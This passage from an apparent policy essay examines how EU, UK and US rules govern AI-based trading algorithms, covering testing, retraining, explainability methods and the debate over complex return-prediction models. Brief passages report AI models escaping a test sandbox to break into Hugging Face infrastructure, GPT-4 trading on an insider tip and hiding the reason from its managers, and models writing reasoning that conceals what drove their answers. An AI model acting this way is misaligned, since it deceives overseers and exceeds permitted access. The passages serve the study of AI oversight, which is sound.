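Firms must test a network's behaviour away from their live systems. A firm might replay past crashes and record what the network does, although the replayed prices will not respond to the network's own orders. Keeping the test separate protects the market from a faulty program, provided the program can't get out. Brunnermeier describes a test of hacking skills in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, running with weakened safeguards, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face,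 a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to the test. A network that can only output buy and sell orders could not do this, but a language-model agent with access to software tools might.

A person designated by senior management must then authorise the algorithm, but RTS 6 does not require that person to understand it. The firm must employ enough people with technical knowledge of its strategies, and its risk and compliance staff must have the authority to challenge the traders, but the person who authorises the algorithm need not belong to either group.

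The algorithm starts trading under preset limits on its orders, its positions and the number of markets it uses. The regulation's preamble says that these limits should be cautious and that the firm should watch a new algorithm more closely. The example strategy might begin with 20 contracts instead of 500. This stage first shows the firm how real traders respond. But 20 contracts may hardly move the price, so a good first month is weak evidence of what 500 would do in a thin market.

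Once a year, the firm's risk managers write a report that assesses all its algorithms and its compliance with the rules. Internal auditors check the report, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes a stress test, but the only tests that the European Commission (2016) specified for it measure capacity. The firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume that it reached in the previous six months. The example strategy could pass and still make a crash worse, because the test measures whether the systems can handle the load, not which trades the strategy makes. The firm must separately ensure that the algorithm works in stressed markets, but it chooses the scenarios itself.

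The firm will have used 52 different networks by the time the yearly report is due. How much testing each one needs depends on what counts as a change.

### What ESMA said about AI and retraining

RTS 6 does not mention AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national markets regulators, used its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) to explain how the rules apply to AI. The briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why, but it shows them what a supervisor is likely to ask.

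ESMA defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions or rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Such a system counts as an algorithm even if a trader approves each order before it goes out, because the computer still chose the parameter. The rules on algorithmic trading do not apply if an AI system only alerts a trader to an opportunity and the execution isn't algorithmic either. A firm could therefore routinely follow a language model's advice without testing the model under RTS 6, as long as people decided on the orders and placed them.

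ESMA defines a strategy as a set of decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective through one or more algorithms. Supervisors must be able to observe the trading behaviour it produces and tell the strategy apart from the firm's others. ESMA wanted a common definition because some firms might treat their trading in many markets as one strategy while others claimed to have thousands. The example strategy's objective stays the same from week to week, so its 52 networks are most naturally seen as one strategy that keeps changing.

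A firm must test again after every material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA's examples include retraining a machine-learning component, so the definition, read literally, covers retraining that happens every weekend. But ESMA introduces those examples by saying that it would be good practice to "consider retesting" after such changes. A firm could cite that wording to justify a light check on most weekends, though a supervisor could still demand more under the definition.

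ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the firm keeps a fixed set of test situations and compares each new network with the previous week's. Each retraining reverses the buy-or-sell decision in a random 3% of the situations, and the firm runs its full tests only if more than 5% change. A decision differs from the original network's if retraining has reversed it an odd number of times, so after n weeks the share that differs is

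(1 − 0.94ⁿ) / 2

The strategy differs from the one the firm tested in 23% of situations after ten weeks and 48% after a year, even though no single weekend's change exceeded the limit. Two networks that decided by tossing coins would differ in 50% of situations, so after a year the strategy agrees with the tested one little more often than chance.

The remedy is to compare each network with the last one that went through the full tests. The difference then reaches 5.8% in the second week, and the firm has to run the full tests about 26 times a year. An average over all situations can still hide a dangerous change. A network that behaved as before on 99% of the tests might have reversed its behaviour in the 1% that involve a crash, so the firm would need a separate, stricter limit for those tests.

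The same duties apply when a firm uses somebody else's algorithm. ESMA expects the firm to keep an adequate understanding of the algorithm's design, testing and operation, and to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A firm that rents a language model can suspend it by no longer sending requests, but would struggle to show that it understands the model's design. The firm would also need the supplier to announce every update, since a new version might trade differently given the same prompt.

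### How much the compliance staff must understand

RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's trading algorithms operate, and to be in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm is responsible for explaining how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a guide to the briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, advises firms to set up processes that give compliance staff that general understanding.

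This is the closest that EU trading law comes to a legibility rule, but the inference is weaker than it looks, because a compliance officer could have a general understanding of the example strategy, in the ordinary sense, and still be unable to explain a single decision. It would be enough to know that the strategy forecasts prices from recent prices and orders. Neither RTS 6 nor ESMA specifies which questions the officer should be able to answer, and ESMA does not explain how a firm should check that its explanation matches what drove the network's decisions.

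The preamble to RTS 6 goes further and says that the regular self-assessment should give the firm a "full understanding" of its algorithms and their risks, including algorithms it bought from others. A preamble explains a law's purpose but does not itself create duties. Full understanding is probably unachievable for a network with 76,545 learned numbers, so a supervisor who insisted on it would in effect ban the strategy.

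The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap. Systems on its high-risk list must pass strict checks before they go on the market, but ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is not on the list. The list is reviewed every year, so this could change. For now, the Act may require that people who interact directly with a trading system be told they are dealing with a machine. The example strategy deals only with an exchange, so this requirement would not apply to it.

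The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU (*MiFID RTS 6* in the FCA's handbook), so a London firm has much the same duties as one in the EU.

### Model-risk guidance for US banks

American bank supervisors treat the problem as one of model risk, the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. Their guidance applies to all kinds of models, including those that set loan prices or estimate losses. The standard text was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until April 2026, when the three federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

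The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge, in which experts independent of a model's developers examine it critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should make the model's limitations known and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

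Validators also judge whether the model is conceptually sound. For some models, they may examine the underlying theory. For others, the regulators accept that it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with other models. This is realistic because a neural network that forecasts futures prices has no theory to examine. But if the example strategy and a simpler model agree most of the time, comparing them does not explain the cases where they differ, which may be the ones that matter.

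In principle, this goes further than RTS 6, because it covers whether the idea behind the model makes sense as well as whether the program works. But unlike RTS 6, which is law, the American guidance is not enforceable. It says that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it would not cover a hedge fund running the example strategy.

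Even at a large bank, the example strategy might fall outside the guidance. The regulators excluded generative AI, which produces content such as text, and "agentic" AI, which acts with some independence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that such systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models are still covered. The example strategy generates no text, but it does place its own orders. Brunnermeier uses the word "agent" for any AI system that acts with delegated authority, including a simple trading program that learns by trial and error. Under that definition, the guidance would exclude the example strategy. A commentary in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that the exclusion left bankers to sort out the hardest problems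 themselves.

Examiners were asking about the excluded systems anyway. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that routine examinations now included detailed questions about AI governance, outside suppliers and kill switches. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these systems, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Despite its title, the framework covers everything the OCC used to call artificial intelligence, including AI that banks use in market activities.

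The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to what could go wrong, not to how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC (2026) says that a simple rule-based program authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This suits trading, where a crude program with a large position limit can do more damage than a deep network with a small one. This approach also means that a bank could satisfy an examiner with tight controls and little explanation. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework does not create supervisory expectations for banks, so it guides examiners' questions without settling what a good answer is.

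### What supervisors found

Nordic share prices plunged briefly in May 2022 after a Citigroup trader in London entered a far larger sell order than intended. In 2024 ESMA and the national regulators responded by examining firms' pre-trade controls across the EU. Most firms had built such controls into their trading and risk management, but ESMA found that practices often differed and were "not always robust". The exercise looked at automatic limits but did not test whether compliance staff could explain the algorithms behind the orders.

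In the UK, the FCA came closer to addressing that question in August 2025, when it published a review of algorithmic trading controls at firms that trade with their own money. It found weaknesses at some of them, including sparse records of testing and compliance staff with limited technical knowledge. Those firms did not have an adequate general understanding of algorithms written mostly by people.

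Firms have no reason to announce the faults they catch before launch, so the known failures are a poor guide to how often testing works. But two American cases show how a fault can survive for years in a firm full of experts. Both firms managed money for clients, and neither was subject to RTS 6.

AXA Rosenberg chose shares with a computer model that balanced expected returns against risk. In April 2007 programmers connected a new risk component to the rest of the model. One part worked in decimals and another in percentages, and the code did not convert between them properly. As a result, the model gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as exposure to the same industry. An employee noticed the error in June 2009. According to the SEC, the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to fix it at that time. Clients learned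 of it only in April 2010. The SEC put their losses at about $217 million. In 2011 the firm repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty.

Anyone at the firm could have understood this mistake, and a test comparing the model's risk figures with a hand calculation would probably have found it in 2007. The new component would count as a material change under ESMA's definition, so an EU firm would now have to test it before use. Testing would not have helped after June 2009, because by then the people who understood the fault either did not have the power to correct it or did not use that power.

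Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager known for its use of computer models, stored them in a way that let many employees change a live model's settings without approval. The SEC found that staff had recognised the problem by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Some of the firm's funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and other funds and accounts earned about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and in January 2025 agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

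Even a careful review of those models would have applied to settings that were no longer in use. RTS 6 requires firms to record when a material change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. This helps only if nobody can bypass the record. For the example strategy, the firm could compute a short digital fingerprint of the approved network's numbers and refuse to trade with any file that did not match. Changing just one of the 76,545 numbers, which a person would never notice, would completely change the fingerprint.

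### Signing without understanding

Brunnermeier discusses a rule under which a person must authorise an AI system's actions above a certain size. He sees a trade-off in how often to require approval. If the system rarely needs it, the system acts unchecked when the stakes are high, and if it needs approval all the time, people start to approve everything. The deeper problem is that authorisation presupposes understanding. If nobody can explain the action, the person who approves it knows no more than anyone else, so the firm gains someone to blame but no extra control.

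The sign-off in RTS 6 covers an algorithm rather than a single action, but the same objection applies. A manager who authorises the example strategy every Sunday evening will have approved dozens of networks without incident by the end of the first year, and will probably be reading the reports less carefully by then. The firm could use the comparison with the last fully tested network to decide how often the manager reviews a new one. On the invented numbers, a limit of 5% would lead to about 26 reviews a year, and a limit of 20% to about six. Fewer reviews would leave time for better ones, but the strategy could drift further between them.

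That does not answer the deeper objection. The best reply starts from Brunnermeier's own definition, on which a person can understand a strategy for one question and not for another. A manager who signs for "the algorithm" may well be signing blindly. But the firm could replace the general signature with a list of specific statements, each with its own evidence. For the example strategy, the list might look like this:

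| Statement | Evidence | Still valid after retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| It never holds more than 500 contracts | Ordinary code outside the network that blocks further orders | Yes |
| The firm can stop it and cancel its orders at once | A drill in live trading | Yes, if the surrounding software is unchanged |
| It does not sell faster as prices fall | Tests on past crashes and invented ones | No |
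| It makes money for a reason that will last | An explanation of what the network has learned | No |

A manager can honestly sign the first two statements without knowing anything about neural networks, much as doctors could prescribe aspirin without knowing how it worked. The third depends on tests the firm must repeat for each new network. So the reply works when the evidence for a statement does not depend on what the network has learned, and it weakens as the statements get closer to describing the network's behaviour.

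The statements also have to cover the right risks, because a manager could mistake a limit on position size for a limit on daily losses. If each contract is worth $100,000, a full position of 500 contracts loses $3.5 million when the market falls by 7%. But a network that trades every few seconds can lose far more than that in a day without ever holding more than 500 contracts, if it keeps buying at the top of each small swing and selling at the bottom.

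Liability can also create some control, because a manager who expects to be punished for a failure has a reason to demand smaller limits or more tests, or to refuse to sign. This works only if the manager is willing to risk refusing, which is doubtful when the strategy is profitable and the manager's bonus depends on it. Liability would have been most useful at AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma, where people already understood the fault but nobody with the power to fix it did so in time. Brunnermeier's objection does not apply in such cases, because the firms lacked the will to act rather than an understanding of the fault.

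Liability will not produce evidence for the last statement in the table, however. If nobody at the firm can say what the network has learned, a manager who takes the signature seriously would have to leave that line blank, but RTS 6 would still allow the strategy to trade.

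## Explaining a trained strategy, and the cost of using a simpler one

To fill in that line, the firm would have to find out what its network has learned. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), distinguishes between interpreting a model (following its inner workings) and explaining it (giving reasons for its output). Anyone can do both with a short formula. With a large neural network, firms usually construct an explanation after the decision, and it may be plausible without being faithful to what produced that decision.

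If the available methods are too weak, a regulator could require strategies simple enough to understand without them. The cost of this rule depends on how much better complex models perform, which finance researchers still dispute.

### Scoring the influence of each input

One popular method, known as SHAP, divides a decision among the inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which it was one of the two techniques that British financial firms used most. It relies on a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a joint profit among partners:

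φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the network's average output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have typical ones. In effect, the method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output when input i is added.

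Suppose the example strategy's network outputs −6, so it sells, and that only two inputs matter. The price has just fallen, and there are more sell orders than usual. With typical values for both inputs, the output would be 0. The price fall alone would make it −1, and the extra sell orders alone would make it −2. Adding the price fall first changes the output by −1, and adding it after the sell orders changes the output by −4, from −2 to −6. The price fall's score is the average of these two changes, −2.5. The sell orders score −3.5 by the same method, and the two scores add up to −6.

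A compliance officer might conclude that a falling price makes this network sell. But a network that does the opposite can have exactly the same scores, as network B does here:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither input | 0 | 0 |
| Output with the price fall only | −1 | +1 |
| Output with the sell orders only | −2 | 0 |
| Output with both | −6 | −6 |
| Score for the price fall | −2.5 | −2.5 |
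| Score for the sell orders | −3.5 | −3.5 |

If the price falls tomorrow without a rush of sell orders, network A will sell and network B will buy. The scores correctly divide credit for one decision among its inputs, but they don't predict the next decision.

The real network's 40 inputs form about 1.1 trillion possible sets, so the software has to work from a sample, and its scores vary a little from run to run. Replacing some inputs with typical values can also create markets that could never exist, such as a record price fall during perfectly calm trading. The network's output for such a market affects the scores even though it will never trade in one.

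### Imitating the network with a simpler model

Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to the inputs of one decision and records what the network does each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the cases closest to the original.

Imagine a network that buys after small price falls and sells after large ones. Its output is 4 times the percentage fall, up to a fall of 1%, and then drops by 10 for every further percentage point. After a fall of 0.5%, the output is +2 and the network buys. A formula fitted closely around that point would be

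output = 4 × percentage fall

This is exactly right for small falls, but for a 2% fall it predicts an output of +8, when the network's real output is −6. If the analyst instead fits a straight line to falls spread evenly between 0 and 2%, the line slopes downwards by 3 for each percentage point, which suggests that larger falls make the network sell. The same method gives opposite explanations of the same network, depending on how far the analyst varies the input.

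A counterfactual explanation reports the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, without using a fitted formula. This network would have sold if the price had fallen by 1.4% instead of 0.5%. Anyone with access to the network can confirm that by running it. But the explanation doesn't show whether the network starts buying again after a fall of 3%, or what would happen if other inputs changed too.

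The firm could also try to imitate the whole network with a short list of if-then rules. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once. A list short enough for the compliance staff to follow would therefore probably leave out much of what the network does.

There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and research cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues shows that a model's builder can make the model produce misleading explanations. Even an honest firm could keep adjusting the settings until the explanation looked reassuring. An overseer can guard against this by using the explanation to predict what the network will do in situations the firm did not choose, then running the network to check the prediction. This test follows directly from Brunnermeier's definition of understanding, and it would make ESMA's expectation that trading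 algorithms be explainable somewhat more concrete.

### Asking the system for its reasons

The example strategy can't explain its trades, because its network only outputs a number. Its owner could have a language model write a comment on each trade, but that model would have played no part in the decision. A trading agent built on a language model writes reasons for its own trades, often before it acts, and these may well influence what it does. As Brunnermeier cautions, they still may not reflect how it actually reached its decision.

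In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now well out of date, so current systems may do better or worse.

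An overseer could run the same kind of test on a trading agent by repeating an otherwise identical run many times and adding a rumour about a company to the agent's news feed in half of the runs. If the agent buys the company's shares mostly when it has seen the rumour, but explains its purchases by the company's earnings, its explanations are unfaithful. The overseer would need many runs because the agent's answers can vary.

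An agent may also hide a reason that it has written down elsewhere. In a 2023 experiment, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to improve its results. It received a tip about an unannounced merger and had been told that its managers disapproved of insider trading. It usually bought the shares anyway, then gave the managers another reason, such as market conditions. In one published example, it wrote in its private notes that it could not report the real reason. An overseer would have missed this by reading only the report, but could have caught it with the notes or just a log of the messages the agent received. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

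### Studying the network's internal features

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a network computes before it produces its output. The example strategy's network has two layers of 256 units, and each unit produces a number whenever the network makes a decision. An analyst could record these numbers for a million past decisions and look for a weighted combination of units that is high whenever the market is falling fast. The analyst would then artificially increase that combination and see whether the network sold more. This last step tests whether the network acts on fast falls as well as detecting them.

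For language models, this work is still incomplete. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe research at Anthropic that partly traced the steps by which one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, turned a prompt into an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used such traces to study how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, which was not the method the network had used.

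Analysts also tend to look in a trained strategy for ideas they already have. An analyst who searches for "falling market" may find it but miss a pattern that no trader has named. If the strategy's profit comes from such a pattern, the analyst would have to discover it and then teach it to the overseer.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this in chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with ones it had considered and rejected, and searched for the smallest combination of internal numbers that distinguished the two. They called each such combination a concept, and kept it only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI system could learn it from examples.

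They also tested the search method on familiar concepts. When they strengthened one of these inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, so the network was evidently using the concept.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would have played. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages that Schut and colleagues report.

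| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 25% to 46%. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first placed it where it would provoke a pawn move, then retreated to the same square, because the moved pawn left a weakness near the opponent's king. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained why it worked. The lesson apparently failed to teach another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this theme before the lesson, but rejected it in a new puzzle afterwards.

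The numbers are small, and no comparison group of grandmasters studied ordinary analysis instead. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. Still, the players' comments strongly suggest that they learned something, and the study is some of the best evidence that people can understand ideas a machine found on its own.

A trading firm would find this much harder. AlphaZero stayed the same throughout the study, while the example strategy changes every weekend, so the staff might be learning ideas the network no longer used. The pupils were also among the world's best chess players and could check an idea by playing out the moves. A trader who learned a new market pattern could make or lose money on the next 12 trades whether or not the pattern was real.

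### When a regulator might accept a model nobody can explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the rules that financial authorities apply to banks' and insurers' models. Some of these rules are already close to a legibility rule. Under the standards of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, a firm must not treat an outside supplier's model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Applied strictly, this would exclude most language models. In the 2024 British survey, half the firms only partly understood the AI they used.

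They also point out that the existing guidance calls for the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Authorities ask for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain usually counts as riskier.

They suggest that supervisors first ask developers to justify a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing how the two perform in very different scenarios. A supervisor could then allow a model that falls slightly short of the standard for explanation, provided its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the firm would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its output, keep people in charge and be ready to switch it off quickly. If a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit its use to certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum capital requirement that applies even if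 the model's figure is lower.

This is a sensible compromise for a model that predicts loan defaults, because a bank can compare thousands of predictions with what borrowers later did. It is harder to apply to trading, where a strategy's results are mostly noise and researchers can disagree for years about whether a complex model is better.

### The claim that larger models forecast better

Investors who trade by formula have long believed that models work less well when they become too complicated, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR’s ‘Hard to Believe’ Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025). Malamud, Kelly and Zhou argue the opposite in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), proving under certain assumptions that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. Kelly works at Yale and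 at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar methods.

Their main test forecasts the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 variables, including interest rates, inflation, dividends and last month's return. The model mixes these in random proportions and takes the sine or cosine of each mixture to create a new input, called a feature. It repeats this to produce up to 12,000 features. It then finds a coefficient for each feature using only the previous 12 months of returns, forecasts the next month's return and invests in proportion to that forecast.

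With 12,000 unknown coefficients and 12 observations, infinitely many solutions fit the past perfectly. The model chooses the one with the smallest coefficients, or accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for even smaller ones by minimising

average squared error + z × (sum of the squared coefficients)

where a larger z shrinks the coefficients further. When there are about as many features as observations, only one solution fits, and its forecasts swing wildly. As the number of features grows, the model has more solutions to choose from and can find one with smaller coefficients, so its forecasts become steadier. Meanwhile, the extra features let it approximate more complicated relationships. To the question of how many features an analyst should use, Kelly (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, answers "the largest P you can compute", with P standing for the number of features.

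On data from 1926 to 2020, the largest models earned an annual Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of about 0.4. Kelly reports that this approach nearly doubled the ratio from holding the market, and that the strategy sold almost all its shares before 14 of 15 recessions. Later slides with the same title, *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025), report the same pattern in foreign shares, bonds and futures, and extend the claim to choosing among individual US shares using 130 characteristics of each company. Kelly argues that a small model is preferable only if it has the right form, and that no model ever does, though he doesn't recommend adding irrelevant data.

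### A simple formula inside the large model

*Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) reports that at least six papers have criticized the result. The most useful one on legibility is by Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago, because it explains what the 12,000-feature model does.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, starts from a general fact about models with more features than observations. Their forecast is always a weighted average of the returns they trained on, so this one is a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns. The weights depend on how closely the 15 original pieces of information in each past month resemble today's. With this many features, the similarity between two months is close to

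similarity = exp(−2 × distance²)

where the distance measures how far apart the two months' information is. At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.61, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.14.

Interest rates and dividends change slowly, so the month most similar to this one is usually last month. The model therefore gives recent returns the most weight and buys when the market has been rising, a strategy traders call momentum. When its inputs become more volatile, past months are less similar to the current one, so their weights shrink and the model holds less. Nagel finds that the model sold before recessions because it was reacting to this volatility, not because it was predicting the downturn.

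He then built a strategy with the same behaviour that a person could calculate in a spreadsheet. It gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the recent volatility of the 15 pieces of information. This strategy takes positions very similar to the large model's and performs about as well.

The formula also shows when the large model would fail. Nagel altered the historical returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from its data should have started betting on reversals, but this one kept buying after rises and lost money. In his view, it never learned that momentum was profitable, and just happened to follow a momentum strategy during a century when that strategy made money.

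That explanation took more than two and a half years. Kelly was presenting the result by September 2022, and Nagel's paper first appeared in June 2025, even though the method and data were public and some of the field's leading researchers were interested. The example strategy's owner would have a week and a small staff to explain a secret network.

### Replies and a new test

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or results. 양 (2025) lists their answers to individual critics in *Virtue of Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University. According to the slides, Kelly and Malamud describe Nagel's formula as a distillation, meaning a small model that copies what a large one has learned. They also say it is unsurprising that a model misses a pattern when someone changes the returns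 but not the other data.

That may be a fair defence of the theory, but it wouldn't reassure an overseer. Both sides accept that a short formula imitates the model, and neither expects the model to detect a change from momentum to reversal. This matters more for deciding how much money to risk on the model than whether it "learned" the formula.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when the 15 pieces of information are fake. Kelly and Malamud replaced them with series that moved similarly but were unrelated to returns, and the model lost its forecasting ability. Nagel removed most of their predictive content, and the strategy earned nearly as much as before. His version kept the actual timing of volatile periods, which may explain the difference.

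Other critics questioned the comparison with small models. Daniel Buncic found that simple models did better when he let them include a constant term and averaged the forecasts from different random features before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud answer that the constant term lets the model copy momentum, and that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. Cartea, Jin and Shi showed that errors in the input data can make larger models worse, but Kelly and Malamud reply that enough noise will ruin any model.

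The most recent test went against the large model. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, added a constant term and compared the model with a strategy that invests in proportion to the average return of the past 12 months. These are the yearly Sharpe ratios:

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
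| Follow the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The large model did slightly better than the 12-month average before 1975 and no better afterwards. Over the whole period, its returns had a 0.97 correlation with those of the simple strategy, and both did worse than holding the market. When Guo and colleagues scrambled the timing of the features, about two-thirds of the scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one, which makes it doubtful that the features contained useful information.

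More data won't settle the matter soon. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.4 needs about 25 years of results before its average return is two standard errors above zero. Showing by the same standard that 0.45 is better than 0.43 would take roughly 600 years for two strategies this closely correlated. If a supervisor allowed unexplained models only when they were unambiguously better, no market-timing strategy of this kind could qualify on its live results within a person's working life.

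### Counting parameters is the wrong test

A simplicity rule needs a way to measure simplicity, and the obvious one is to count parameters. By that measure the 12,000-feature model is extremely complex. But the penalty on large coefficients stops most of them from doing much. Statisticians measure this with the effective degrees of freedom, which indicate how many freely chosen parameters would give a model the same flexibility:

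effective degrees of freedom = 1 + Σ dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + z)

The 1 is for the constant term, and dⱼ² measures how much the data vary along the jth independent direction. As z grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero. When Guo and colleagues chose z from the data, the formula gave a median of about 2.5. A rule capping parameters at 100 would therefore have banned a model about as flexible as one with two or three parameters. The Belgian regulator's count of mechanisms has a similar weakness.

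The cost also depends on whether the rule limits the search or the final strategy. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares portfolio models that use every available factor with models that keep only a few. When trained on 180 months of data, the selective models achieved the higher Sharpe ratio only if they could choose from more than about 180,000 candidate factors. A rule that limited the search would have lost this gain, but one that limited the final model might have kept it. The selected factors might still be hard to understand if each is a complicated formula.

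### What a simplicity rule would cost

For monthly bets on the US stock market, the evidence suggests that a simplicity rule would cost very little. An investor who had to use Nagel's formula would have given up hardly any of the large model's profit, and would have known in what kind of market the strategy was likely to lose money.

This conclusion doesn't apply to every strategy. Nagel's main objection is that 12 observations are too few to learn anything complicated. If the example strategy makes a decision every three seconds for six and a half hours a day, it collects almost two million observations a year, or about 26 for each of its 76,545 numbers. Many of them are nearly identical, but the network still has far more to learn from. Nagel also accepts that a model choosing among thousands of shares might work with a shorter history, because it can use one company's returns to learn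 about another's. In those settings, a large model may well find patterns that a short formula would miss.

The firm could estimate the cost for its own strategy by building the best readable imitation it can and running both on the same later data. Suppose the network would earn $10 million a year after costs. If the imitation would earn $9 million, a rule requiring the simpler strategy would cost the firm $1 million a year, and the firm might prefer the imitation anyway because it is easier to control. If the imitation would earn only $2 million, the rule would cost $8 million a year, but nobody at the firm can explain that $8 million. It might come from a real pattern, a fault in the test or a risk that hasn't materialised yet.

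Someone other than the strategy's developer should choose the simpler model for this comparison, because a developer who has to justify a complex model has an incentive to pick a weak alternative. The 12,000-feature model looked impressive when the original study compared it with holding the market, but unremarkable when the later study compared it with a 12-month average.

The cost to the firm also differs from the cost to society. Much of a fast trading strategy's profit comes from other traders, so if the firm earns $8 million less, those traders may keep most of that money. Society loses only to the extent that the network made prices more accurate or trading cheaper for everyone else.

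The dispute also shows that a legibility rule can require a model to be understood without requiring it to be simple. The model still has 12,000 features, but an overseer who has read Nagel's paper can say roughly what it will do and why. A legibility rule could let a firm use a network of any size if the firm supplied an equally good explanation, tested on situations that someone else had chosen. Most trained strategies have no such explanation yet, and a strategy that changes every weekend would need a new one by Monday.

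## Limits that work without understanding the strategy

A regulator who can't get a good explanation of a strategy can still limit the damage it could do. A cap on borrowing or order size works the same way whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision, and it stays in force when a firm retrains its network. But the cap also restricts strategies that would have done no harm.

Regulators can impose such limits on products through product intervention. They need evidence that a type of product is hurting buyers, but they don't have to examine each product before it goes on sale. In July 2018 ESMA temporarily banned selling retail investors binary options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing. A month later it restricted contracts for difference (CFDs), which pay the change in an asset's price. National regulators later replaced these measures with their own. Australia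 adopted similar limits on CFDs in 2021 and has published detailed figures on what happened next.

### Capping leverage and closing positions early

Leverage is the size of a position divided by the money the client puts down, which brokers call margin. Australian brokers typically offered 500:1 on major currency pairs until ASIC's order cut the maximum to 30:1, according to *Extension of the CFD product intervention order* (ASIC, 2021). The limits are tighter for assets whose prices move more, down to 2:1 for cryptoassets. The table shows what a client with A$1,000 could lose at each ratio.

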